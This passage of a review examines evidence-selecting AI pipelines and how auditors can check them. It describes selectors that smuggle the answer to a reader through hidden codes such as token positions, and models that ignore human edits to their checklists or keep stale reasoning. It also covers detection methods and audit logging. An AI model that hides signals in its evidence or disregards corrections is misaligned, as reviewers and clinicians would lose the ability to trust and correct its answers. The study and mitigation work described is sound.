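Liu and colleagues found a real case much like this. From a positive review of a beer's appearance, a jointly trained selector passed on only a full stop, and the reader predicted "positive". They call the example cherry-picked, but they also measured how easily a reader learns from meaningless text. They trained a reader on fragments from a selector that picked 10% of each review practically at random, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A reader trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little information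 about sentiment. The first reader's accuracy didn't carry over well to new reviews, which suggests it had mostly memorised accidental patterns. In joint training, though, the selector can make such patterns more regular.

The selector can also encode the answer in the position of the item it picks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trained a selector to pass on a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit. The reader named the digit with 96.0% accuracy, because the selector had recognised it and signalled it through the pixel's location. The paper also proves that whenever the input fully determines the answer, and there are no more possible answers than input features, joint training with a penalty on longer selections works best when the selector picks at most one feature.

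Jethani and colleagues identify a related problem, in which the evidence looks normal but omits information the selector used to choose it. Suppose a nurse asks about a hip replacement. The selector uses a hospital list to establish that this is major surgery, but passes on only the last-dose sentence. The reader, which has learned to apply whichever rule it receives, correctly answers "three days", but the nurse never sees the sentence that determined which rule applied. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls inputs that determine the selection in this way "switch features" and shows that two well-known joint training methods can leak information through them under broader conditions than the earlier proof covered.

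Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanations" for evidence that carries information in a way its users wouldn't expect. To see whether real selections contain such information, they removed all the words and trained a separate classifier to guess a pipeline's decision from the selected positions alone:

| Task (accuracy in %) | Guessing | Joint training (2016 design) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
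| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Topics of news articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Sentiment of electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Results of clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the readers used the positions. The pattern may also have innocent causes, such as positive and negative reviewers tending to put their verdicts in different places.

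### Ways to prevent or detect a code

FRESH trains its selector before its reader exists, so training doesn't reward the selector for passing the reader a code. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) also trains the two stages separately, to prevent one from dominating the other. Separate training reduces the risk of a code but doesn't remove it, because FRESH's reader still learns from the selector's output and can pick up any accidental regularity in it. That may be why the positions revealed some of FRESH's decisions.

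*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposes an earlier remedy, which trains an adversary to ensure that the selector leaves out no useful information. Zheng and colleagues object that a selector could pass on all the relevant text and still hide a code in the first words of its selection. The additional text would only make the code harder to notice.

Jethani and colleagues propose a direct check, EVAL-X. They train an independent evaluator on random selections of the input, keeping each part with a probability of one half, and then have it predict the answer from the selector's choices. In the toy case, commas would have appeared about equally often with "yes" and "no" during the evaluator's training, so a lone comma wouldn't help it predict the answer. Training a new reader on the selector's own output wouldn't expose the code, because the new reader would learn it too.

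Liu and colleagues instead train an attacker, a second selector that picks text to make the reader give the wrong answer. If the reader associates a full stop with "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. They also train the reader to give both answers equal probability on the attacker's selections. This lowered the attacker's success rate to around 50%, close to chance. In all nine tests on beer reviews, the first selector's choices also came closer to the text that human annotators had marked, by up to 9.0 points of F1.

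Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy, predict-select-verify, changes the order of the stages. The model *m* first predicts an answer from the full text *x*. A selector then chooses words *h*, which count as evidence only if the same model gives the same answer from them alone:

$$\hat{y} = m(x), \qquad m(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$$

A code can't influence the answer, because the answer comes before the selection. Accuracy doesn't drop either. Grow-and-Clip follows the same order, but it checks the evidence with a separate reader instead of the model that gave the answer.

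The verification step means little if the model would give the same answer without any text, so developers should also run it on an empty selection. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a model may behave arbitrarily on text with missing words. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by adding randomly highlighted texts to the training data. The main drawback of their design is that, as with Grow-and-Clip, no one can control the answer by editing the evidence.

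Free-text rationales can leak the answer more openly, by stating it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, present a test that tries to give credit only for new information:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are probably giving the answer away.
2. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the rest of the rationale stays largely the same.
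3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct answer from all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.

The score is the average gain in log-probability for the correct answer *y* when the evaluator Φ sees the rationale *r* as well as the question *x*, compared with a model Θ that sees only the question:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

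One of the test questions is about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. These are the average scores for four kinds of rationale on the same dataset of yes-or-no questions:

| Rationale | RORA | Same score without leak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts (people can ride horses) | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| The question restated as a claim | 0.043 | 0.505 |
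| Only "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Without leak protection, the bare answer scores close to 0.693 (ln 2), the difference between certainty and a coin toss. With RORA it scores close to zero, and adding the answer to the facts hardly changes their score. RORA's scores for individual rationales correlated at 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for an earlier method. But RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is true. It also trains its own evaluator, so a high score doesn't show that a pipeline's reader used the information.

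### A reader with another route to the answer

Even if the selector passes on genuine evidence, the reader may not depend on it. The reader may produce the answer from parametric memory or, in a looser pipeline, still have access to the full input. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests the looser kind, in which a model first fills in a readable structure, such as a checklist, and then gives its decision. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the structure, so there is exactly one correct decision after any edit to the structure.

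In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer using an eight-item checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, it correctly lowered the grade to 6. In another example, they corrected a faulty checklist so that two items were true, and the grade fell from 6 to 2. The paper describes the faulty checklist as supporting the original 6, but only four of its items are marked true, so the model's grade didn't follow from its checklist even before the edit.

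The researchers tested twelve open models with up to 235 billion parameters. They first measured how often a model's decision followed from its own structure, and then how often its decisions were consistent both before and after an edit. The difference is the share of cases that looked faithful only until someone changed the structure. These are averages of the published figures for all twelve models:

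| Benchmark | Structure that the researchers edited | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | Checklist | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | Database-style query | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Record of each step | 46% | 23% | 24 |

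Somov and colleagues report average gaps of around 18 to 23 points on the three benchmarks other than TabFact. On CRUXEval, about half the cases that were consistent before the edit became inconsistent after it. The small gap on TabFact isn't reassuring, because the models' decisions seldom followed from their queries in the first place.

Larger models were not reliably easier to control. They did fairly well at grading, where the gap for the three largest was 6 to 13 points. But on CRUXEval, the largest model was consistent before the edit in 74% of cases, and both before and after it in only 16%. It could probably work out the result from the program itself, without using the edited steps.

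Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is worrying for anyone relying on expert corrections. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could correct only structures that a model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

Somov and colleagues then tried three ways to make models follow the edits. The first was a stronger prompt that told the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth. The results varied widely. On fact-checking, the share of cases consistent before and after the edit rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B but fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen-3 8B.

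They also trained two models on pairs of responses, one that followed the edit and a "stubborn" one that didn't, so that the models would prefer the first. This preference training helped more consistently, though the gains were often small:

| Consistent before and after the edit | Grading | Fact-checking | Tables | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, standard prompt | 52% | 31% | 19% | 30% |
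| Qwen-3 8B, strongest prompt | 63% | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen-3 8B, preference training | 73% | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, standard prompt | 27% | 26% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, strongest prompt | 17% | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, preference training | 29% | 29% | 18% | 34% |

An external tool worked best. The model only had to pass the structure to a program, which applied the rule. Across the eight models tested this way, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases, but two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on grading because they struggled to copy the checklist into the tool call.

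The tool provided this control but lowered average accuracy from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on tables, and from 40% to 30% on programs. The tool applies the rule to whatever structure it receives, while a model working alone can sometimes reach the right answer despite a faulty structure.

The study doesn't test a strict bottleneck. The prompt still contained the student's answer, the claim, the table or the program, so the models could always base their decision on that input instead of the structure. The standard prompt also contained no warning that someone might have edited the structure, so a model could reasonably have treated a conflict between the structure and the input as a mistake. The results apply most directly to pipelines that pass on the full input along with the evidence, like the one for overdose deaths. A model that received the checklist without the student's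 answer would have to rely mostly on the checklist, but the study didn't test this.

### Old reasoning and new evidence

An edit can also fail because the system still uses reasoning it produced before the change. Li, Shi and Li (2026) studied this in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, MuSiQue. They made two versions of the evidence for each question, for example by changing where Jimmy Fallon was born, and had a model write its reasoning for each. Then they paired the reasoning from one version with the evidence from the other and asked for an answer.

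They did this in two ways. In "continuation", the old reasoning appeared as the model's own thinking, after the current evidence, and the model went straight on to answer. In a "separate call", a new request contained the old reasoning followed by the current evidence. On HotpotQA, this made a very large difference:

| Model | Answers that followed current evidence: continuation | Separate call | Accuracy gained from reasoning that matched the evidence: continuation | Separate call |
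|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |

Across both datasets, the separate call made the models follow the current evidence 29.9 to 60.6 points more often. Deleting the reasoning would be a poor test of control, because it lowers accuracy by about the same amount in both set-ups (last two columns), even though they respond very differently to a conflict.

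Telling Qwen3-14B to check its old reasoning against the evidence didn't help, as it followed the evidence in only 12.9% of cases. It followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases when it reasoned again from the current evidence in a separate call, with the old reasoning marked as possibly outdated, but this roughly doubled the amount of text generated. Putting the old reasoning last in that call lowered the share of cases in which the model followed the evidence by 31 to 36 points on HotpotQA for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, but by only 7 for gpt-oss-20b.

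This appears to conflict with *Breaking the Chain*, where models often ignored the text inserted just before their answer. One likely reason for the difference is that the old reasoning stated an answer the model could copy, while a checklist or record of steps required further work. Li and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly stated its answer, so vaguer reasoning may have less influence. When the hospital corrects the leaflet, the system also has to discard any reasoning based on the old version and run every later stage again.

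### Making corrections take effect

Control is strongest when the reader can't see the rest of the input and an ordinary program does the last step. Suppose the Corvaban reader sees only the selected sentence and extracts the number of days from it. A program then subtracts that number from the date of the operation. For major surgery on 20 May, an extracted number of three gives 17 May as the date of the last dose. If a pharmacist changes the three to seven, the program will always give 13 May, because it has no other source for the number.

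The neural reader still has to process any change to the sentence itself, and it might enter "three" from memory. Developers can measure how often this happens by editing the evidence, rerunning the later stages, and comparing each result with the one the edit implies. The new values should be plausible, since Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date more often when the replacement was implausible. Other edits should preserve the meaning, such as rewording the sentence or removing a comma. If these change the answer, the reader may depend on a code or some other accident of wording.

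A reader that ignored 3% of such edits would have about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests (0.97<sup>100</sup> = 0.048). Passing all 100 is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 3%, but only for edits like the ones tested.

Many questions have no fixed rule that leads from the evidence to the answer. If a nurse asks which painkiller is safest for a particular patient, no program can derive the answer from one extracted number, and an edit to the leaflet may reasonably change the answer in several ways. Developers can still hide the rest of the input and test such edits, but a pharmacist would have to judge whether each new answer was right.

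## What the records of a pipeline let an auditor check

An auditor can test how a pipeline behaves by editing the evidence and rerunning the later stages, but only while all its parts still exist. A review board that meets three months after an operation may have only the log, in which case it can check only what the developers chose to store.

To replay an answer, the board needs the version of each source and the exact place the evidence came from. It also needs every candidate the selector considered, with its score, and the text the selector passed on. For the reader, it needs the model version, the full prompt and the output, and for each check, the result. An invented record for the question "How long before major surgery should a patient stop Corvaban?" might look like this:

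| Entry | Stored content |
|---|---|
| Source | Corvaban leaflet, edition 7, with a stored copy |
| Candidates and scores | Restart sentence 0.81; last-dose sentence 0.78; tooth-extraction sentence 0.40; stroke sentence 0.12 |
| Selection rule | Pass on the highest-scoring sentence |
| Passed to the reader | "Most patients can restart the drug two days after an operation." |
| Reader | Model version, prompt version 12, full text of the prompt |
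| Output | "Two days", citing the restart sentence |
| Check 1: is the quotation in the source? | Passed |
| Check 2: does the quotation support the answer? | Passed |

The board can find three faults here without rerunning anything. The selector scored the restart sentence slightly above the right one, the reader treated days after an operation as days before it, and the second check passed the result. Without the list of candidates, the board would not know that the right sentence had ranked second, or that sending the reader the top two sentences would have included it. The record doesn't show why the score was 0.81 if a neural network computed it, and the reader may still have taken "two days" from memory.

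Replaying a run can mean calling the models again or only reusing their stored responses. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) has to reuse stored responses because its pipeline used Claude Sonnet 5 through an interface that offers no control over randomness. The software stores each response under a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes. A replay passes only if no response is missing and the final output is identical to the original. A passing replay confirms that the stored responses lead to the published answers, but not that the model would give those responses again.

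Even a measurement taken from the records can change unnoticed. After Chauhan altered the first stage of the pipeline, a script that evaluated a later stage used 90 cases instead of 97 without warning, and reported 0.533 instead of 0.526. Chauhan has since changed the script so that it always uses one stored output of the first stage.

### Finding the stage at fault

Chauhan's pipeline answers research questions from a pool of 27,487 papers. It has to find the right papers, cite the page and the table or figure that contain the answer, and then give the answer. When it cites the wrong page, the output alone doesn't show whether the pipeline's reader selected the wrong page or never received the right one.

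To separate the two, Chauhan took 97 pairs of a question and a paper in which the pipeline had already found the right paper. The selector had then picked four pages with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query. Chauhan compared these pages, and the page the reader cited, with the page that human annotators had marked:

| Did the reader receive the annotators' page? | Pairs | Cited the right page | Cited a wrong page | Cited nothing |
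|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 52 | 45 | 3 | 4 |
| No | 45 | 7 | 24 | 14 |

When the reader had the right page, it cited that page correctly in 45 of 48 attempts, so improving its prompt could have helped very little. The main fault was in page selection, which failed in almost half the cases.

The reader was allowed to cite nothing when it lacked the right page, but it more often cited a wrong location, so a developer who checked only for empty citations would have found 14 failures and missed 24. The reader could give the seven correct citations because the prompt also listed the caption and page number of every table and figure, including those on pages it had never read. An auditor who had a log of the selected pages, but not of the full prompt, might have attributed these seven to luck.

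The log alone wasn't enough, because only the annotators' labels showed which page was right. A hospital doing the same would need a pharmacist to mark the right sentence for a sample of questions.

BM25 works badly inside a single paper, where most pages share the same vocabulary. Chauhan now gives the reader the whole paper, since a typical one has about 19,000 tokens and fits easily into the model's context. BM25 remains only as a fallback for very long papers, and the test set contained none. On the development questions, the change raised evidence F1 from 0.384 to 0.456.

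The fix also removed the record that had exposed the fault. The reader now receives about 23 pages instead of four, so the log is much less useful for narrowing down where an answer could have come from. This tradeoff is good for a benchmark and probably for many users, but worse for an auditor, who now has to rely mostly on the reader's own citation to know which page mattered.

The records also contained evidence of another fault, which could not be seen in the accuracy figures. On 50 multiple-choice test questions, the pipeline chose option A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Chauhan had the model answer each question again with the options in different orders and took a majority vote. This changed four answers and raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92.

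### Evidence lost between stages

A record of what the selector chose doesn't show what the reader received. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the step between selection and reading. They gave three language models 600 questions that require both a table and a linked Wikipedia passage. Each model selected a link, and another component then had to fetch the passage for the reader.

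In 1,463 cases, the selected passage existed in the collection and matched the one the dataset expected. Looking it up by its identifier always returned it. A BM25 search for its title, run only on the passage text, left it out of the top five results in 389 cases (26.6%). The best search method, which combined several rankings and then reordered the results, missed it in 14 cases.

A sensible developer who has the identifier would look it up directly, so 26.6% is not a typical failure rate. But many pipelines do turn a choice back into a search query, and if the log records only the choice, an auditor can't see the loss. The loss can also greatly affect the answer. In 64 cases, deleting the selected passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points, while deleting another passage of similar length made little difference. Vohra and colleagues chose these cases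 because the passage had mattered in earlier runs, so the result shows how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

Their audit format requires developers to declare which object has to arrive, how to match its identifiers, how many of the returned passages count, and which records the run should contain. If a run should contain two passing records and one disappears, the pass rate is still 100%, but the audit software uses the list of expected records to mark the run as unverifiable. Without this check, a hospital system that crashed on difficult questions and logged only the completed runs could look flawless.

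The format uses hashes to check that the files haven't changed since they were hashed. As Vohra and colleagues acknowledge, a hash doesn't prove who produced a log or when. A vendor could write a clean log after the accident and hash that. To rule this out, the board would need an outside safeguard, such as signed timestamps.

### How errors compound

Every additional stage is another place where an answer can go wrong. If stage *i* succeeds with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the failures are independent, the whole pipeline succeeds with probability

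$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad 0.9^4 = 0.656$$

If failures are independent, four stages that each work 90% of the time give a pipeline that works about 66% of the time. But failures are rarely independent. The pipeline works 90% of the time if all four stages fail on the same difficult questions, and only 60% of the time if no two stages ever fail on the same question. An auditor who has only the average success rate of each stage can't tell where in this range the pipeline falls, so the records have to link the stages' results for each question.

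A later stage can also recover from an earlier failure. *DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens in a pipeline that answers questions about long documents with tables and charts. The pipeline first picks pages from small images of the whole document and divides those pages into numbered blocks. A model then links blocks to intermediate conclusions in a graph and gives an answer.

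For questions that need one page, the first stage found the page in 78.3% of cases. The final answer was right in 61.7% of these, and in 20.0% of the cases where the page was missing:

$$0.783 \times 0.617 + 0.217 \times 0.200 = 0.526$$

This agrees with the 52.6% accuracy that Xiang and colleagues measured. For questions that need several pages, the first stage found all the needed pages in only 46.5% of cases, and overall accuracy was 40.0%. With all the pages, accuracy was 60.2%.

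Xiang and colleagues call the first stage the main bottleneck, and it does explain why the pipeline does worse on questions that need several pages. But about 40% of the answers were wrong even when the first stage had found every page needed, for both single-page and multi-page questions. If the questions on which page selection now fails are no harder than the rest, perfect selection would raise accuracy by roughly 9 points on single-page questions and 20 points on multi-page ones. More errors would remain than it removed, and those must come from the later stages. Chauhan's reader, by contrast, made few errors once it received the right page.

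### Checking support before answering

A pipeline can also check its answer and withhold it if the check fails. Chauhan built a check in which the model receives the question, the answer and the text of the cited pages, and judges whether those pages support the answer. It has to reject statements that are true but not in the text. Of 67 answer components, 39 passed.

| Multiple-choice answers | Right | Wrong |
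|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 22 | 3 |
| Failed the check | 15 | 1 |

Without the check, 37 of 41 multiple-choice answers were right, an accuracy of 0.902. If the pipeline withheld every answer that failed the check, it would withhold 15 right answers and one wrong one. Only 22 of the 41 would then count as right, an accuracy of 0.537, and three wrong answers would remain.

The check is a poor test of correctness, but Chauhan designed it to test whether answers are supported. The model may have seen some of the papers in training, or it may have found the answer on one page and cited another. Some failures may also be the checker's mistakes, since it reads only extracted text, which often lacks equations. The check did slightly better on questions without answer options, where 8 of 14 supported answers were right, compared with 5 of 12 unsupported ones. These samples are too small to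 show much.

The benchmark scores an empty answer the same as a wrong one, so a system can never gain by withholding an answer. A hospital would score them differently. But showing the answer with a warning that the cited page doesn't seem to support it is better than withholding it. Chauhan likewise uses the check to report problems rather than block answers.

### Complete records and wrong answers

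The easiest checks to automate concern a record's structure: whether every identifier exists, every link leads somewhere and every run repeats exactly. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) shows that a pipeline can pass all these checks and still give mostly wrong answers. Its pipeline answers questions about company filings by following links in a graph from company to filing to page to evidence. Lunyakin tested it on 145 questions from the FinanceBench dataset.

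All 426 pieces of evidence the pipeline selected had a complete chain of links back to a page, and a second retrieval run selected the same evidence for all 145 questions. But automatic scoring counted only 11.0% of the answers as correct, and the F1 score for citing the right evidence was 0.515. For ordinary BM25 search, the figures were 11.7% and 0.463.

The accuracy figures are probably too low, because the scoring requires exact matches and a model that graded more leniently accepted 30% of a sample of 30 answers. The reader was also a small model, with eight billion parameters. Even so, the structural scores provide almost no evidence of correctness, because a program with no randomness repeats its selections on the same data, including its mistakes.

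The records still helped explain why the pipeline had picked particular evidence. When asked for Amazon's net income in 2019, the pipeline answered correctly, but two of the three passages it selected were about 2017. According to the log, retrieval required the company to match, while the year only affected the score. Across the test, the pipeline never selected evidence about another company, but about a fifth of its evidence was from the wrong period. For the Amazon question, BM25 ranked a page from Nike's filing first, and its log contained only a similarity score to explain why.

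A structural check can also miss failures it doesn't test for. In an earlier version of Lunyakin's graph, several pieces of evidence could share a link, and each new piece overwrote the identifier stored on that link. Every chain still led to a page, but the identifier could belong to a different piece of evidence. Lunyakin found the error because the audit also compared each identifier with the evidence it was supposed to describe. Counting complete chains alone would have given a perfect result. Another of the audit's checks still has this kind of weakness, because it confirms that the log contains a path to each piece of evidence but doesn't rebuild the path from the graph to confirm that it exists.

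Xiang and colleagues tested three properties separately instead of treating structure as proof. For provenance, a program checked whether the cited blocks exist in the document, and 99.5% did. For localisation, they compared the pages used in the graph with the pages that annotators had marked. The F1 score was 72.5, so a considerable share of pages were either used but not marked or marked but not used.

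The third test measured what they call causal faithfulness. They hid the blocks that the graph cited and ran the model again, which changed 264 of 319 answers (82.8%). Hiding the same number of uncited blocks changed only 30 of 313 (9.6%). This is strong evidence that the answers depended on the cited blocks, and a log could not have provided it without the experiment.

The test covered only correct answers, but a review board will mostly examine wrong ones. The test also doesn't show that the model followed its own graph. In Xiang and colleagues' formula, the answer depends only on the question and the graph, but the model writes the graph and the answer in one output, with the full pages still in its prompt. It could use the right blocks and ignore the intermediate conclusions it drew from them. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Editing one of those conclusions, as Somov and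 colleagues did with checklists, would test whether the model relies on them.

### Whether people catch more wrong answers

Most users will see only the evidence next to an answer, not the system's log. The earlier experiments by Schuff and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found modest benefits from well-chosen evidence. Recent studies suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the form of the evidence.

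In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with links to three websites, a written explanation, both, or neither. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each judged 15 answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three paragraphs from it, and the third saw only an explanation by a language model.

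Irons and colleagues don't state in figures how many wrong answers each group caught, but their averages allow an estimate. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. The acceptance rate counts the right and the wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers, so with 30% wrong answers, the share caught is

$$\text{caught} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

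The group with the whole article was 85.7% accurate and accepted 71.5% of the answers, which gives 0.5 + 0.142/0.6, or about 74%.

*HoT* (2025) prompts a model to highlight the key facts in a question and the same facts in its reasoning. In its test, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, some with the highlights and some without.

| Study | What people saw | Wrong answers caught |
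|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | The answer alone | 21.8% |
| | With links | 31.8% |
| | With an explanation | 17.2% |
| | With both | 23.1% |
| Irons and colleagues | The whole article | about 74% |
| | Three paragraphs from it | about 81% |
| | An explanation | about 40% |
| *HoT* | Reasoning without highlights | 72.2% |
| | Reasoning with highlights | 54.8% |

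The percentages aren't comparable between studies, because the first study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. Within each study, though, source text or links to it helped people catch mistakes at least as well as the alternatives. Explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, as did highlights selected by the answering model.

The good result for the three paragraphs is relevant to Grow-and-Clip. The program found these paragraphs by searching the article for words from the AI's answer, so it favoured text that resembled the answer, whether or not the answer was right. People still noticed the mistakes, probably because the paragraphs were unaltered. The mistakes were also fairly easy to notice; for example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Canada. People needed 33 seconds per correct judgement with the paragraphs and 46 with the whole article,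 but they also rejected more right answers when they had only the paragraphs.

Irons and colleagues gave the explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people by prompting the model to justify each answer and telling participants that another AI had checked it. Explanations that gave reasons for and against each answer might have done less harm, as such arguments did in the study by Palod and colleagues.

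The highlights in *HoT* saved about 15 seconds per answer and helped people recognise right answers, which they accepted in 84.5% of cases instead of 78.8%. Whether that outweighs the missed errors depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share *e* of its answers are wrong, the highlights change the overall accuracy of people's judgements by

$$5.7\,(1-e) - 17.4\,e$$

percentage points. This is positive only when fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. It also treats accepting a wrong answer as no worse than rejecting a right one, which a hospital would hardly agree with.

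Evidence can't help people who don't look at it, and in the study with links, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Those who received citations could hover over the number to see the web address, and they did so for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Citations increased trust in the answers even when the researchers had taken them at random from other participants' questions, although random citations increased it less than relevant ones.

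People look at the evidence more often when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could open two evidence texts on the same screen. Most of them (64%) opened both texts for every claim. Participants still relied on the AI in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 73.4% where it was right. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how many wrong verdicts they would have accepted without it. Of the participants who also received a written explanation, 55–57% opened all the texts, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

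None of these studies gave people a log of the stages. Lunyakin plans to have finance professionals check answers with and without one, and to measure their time and errors.
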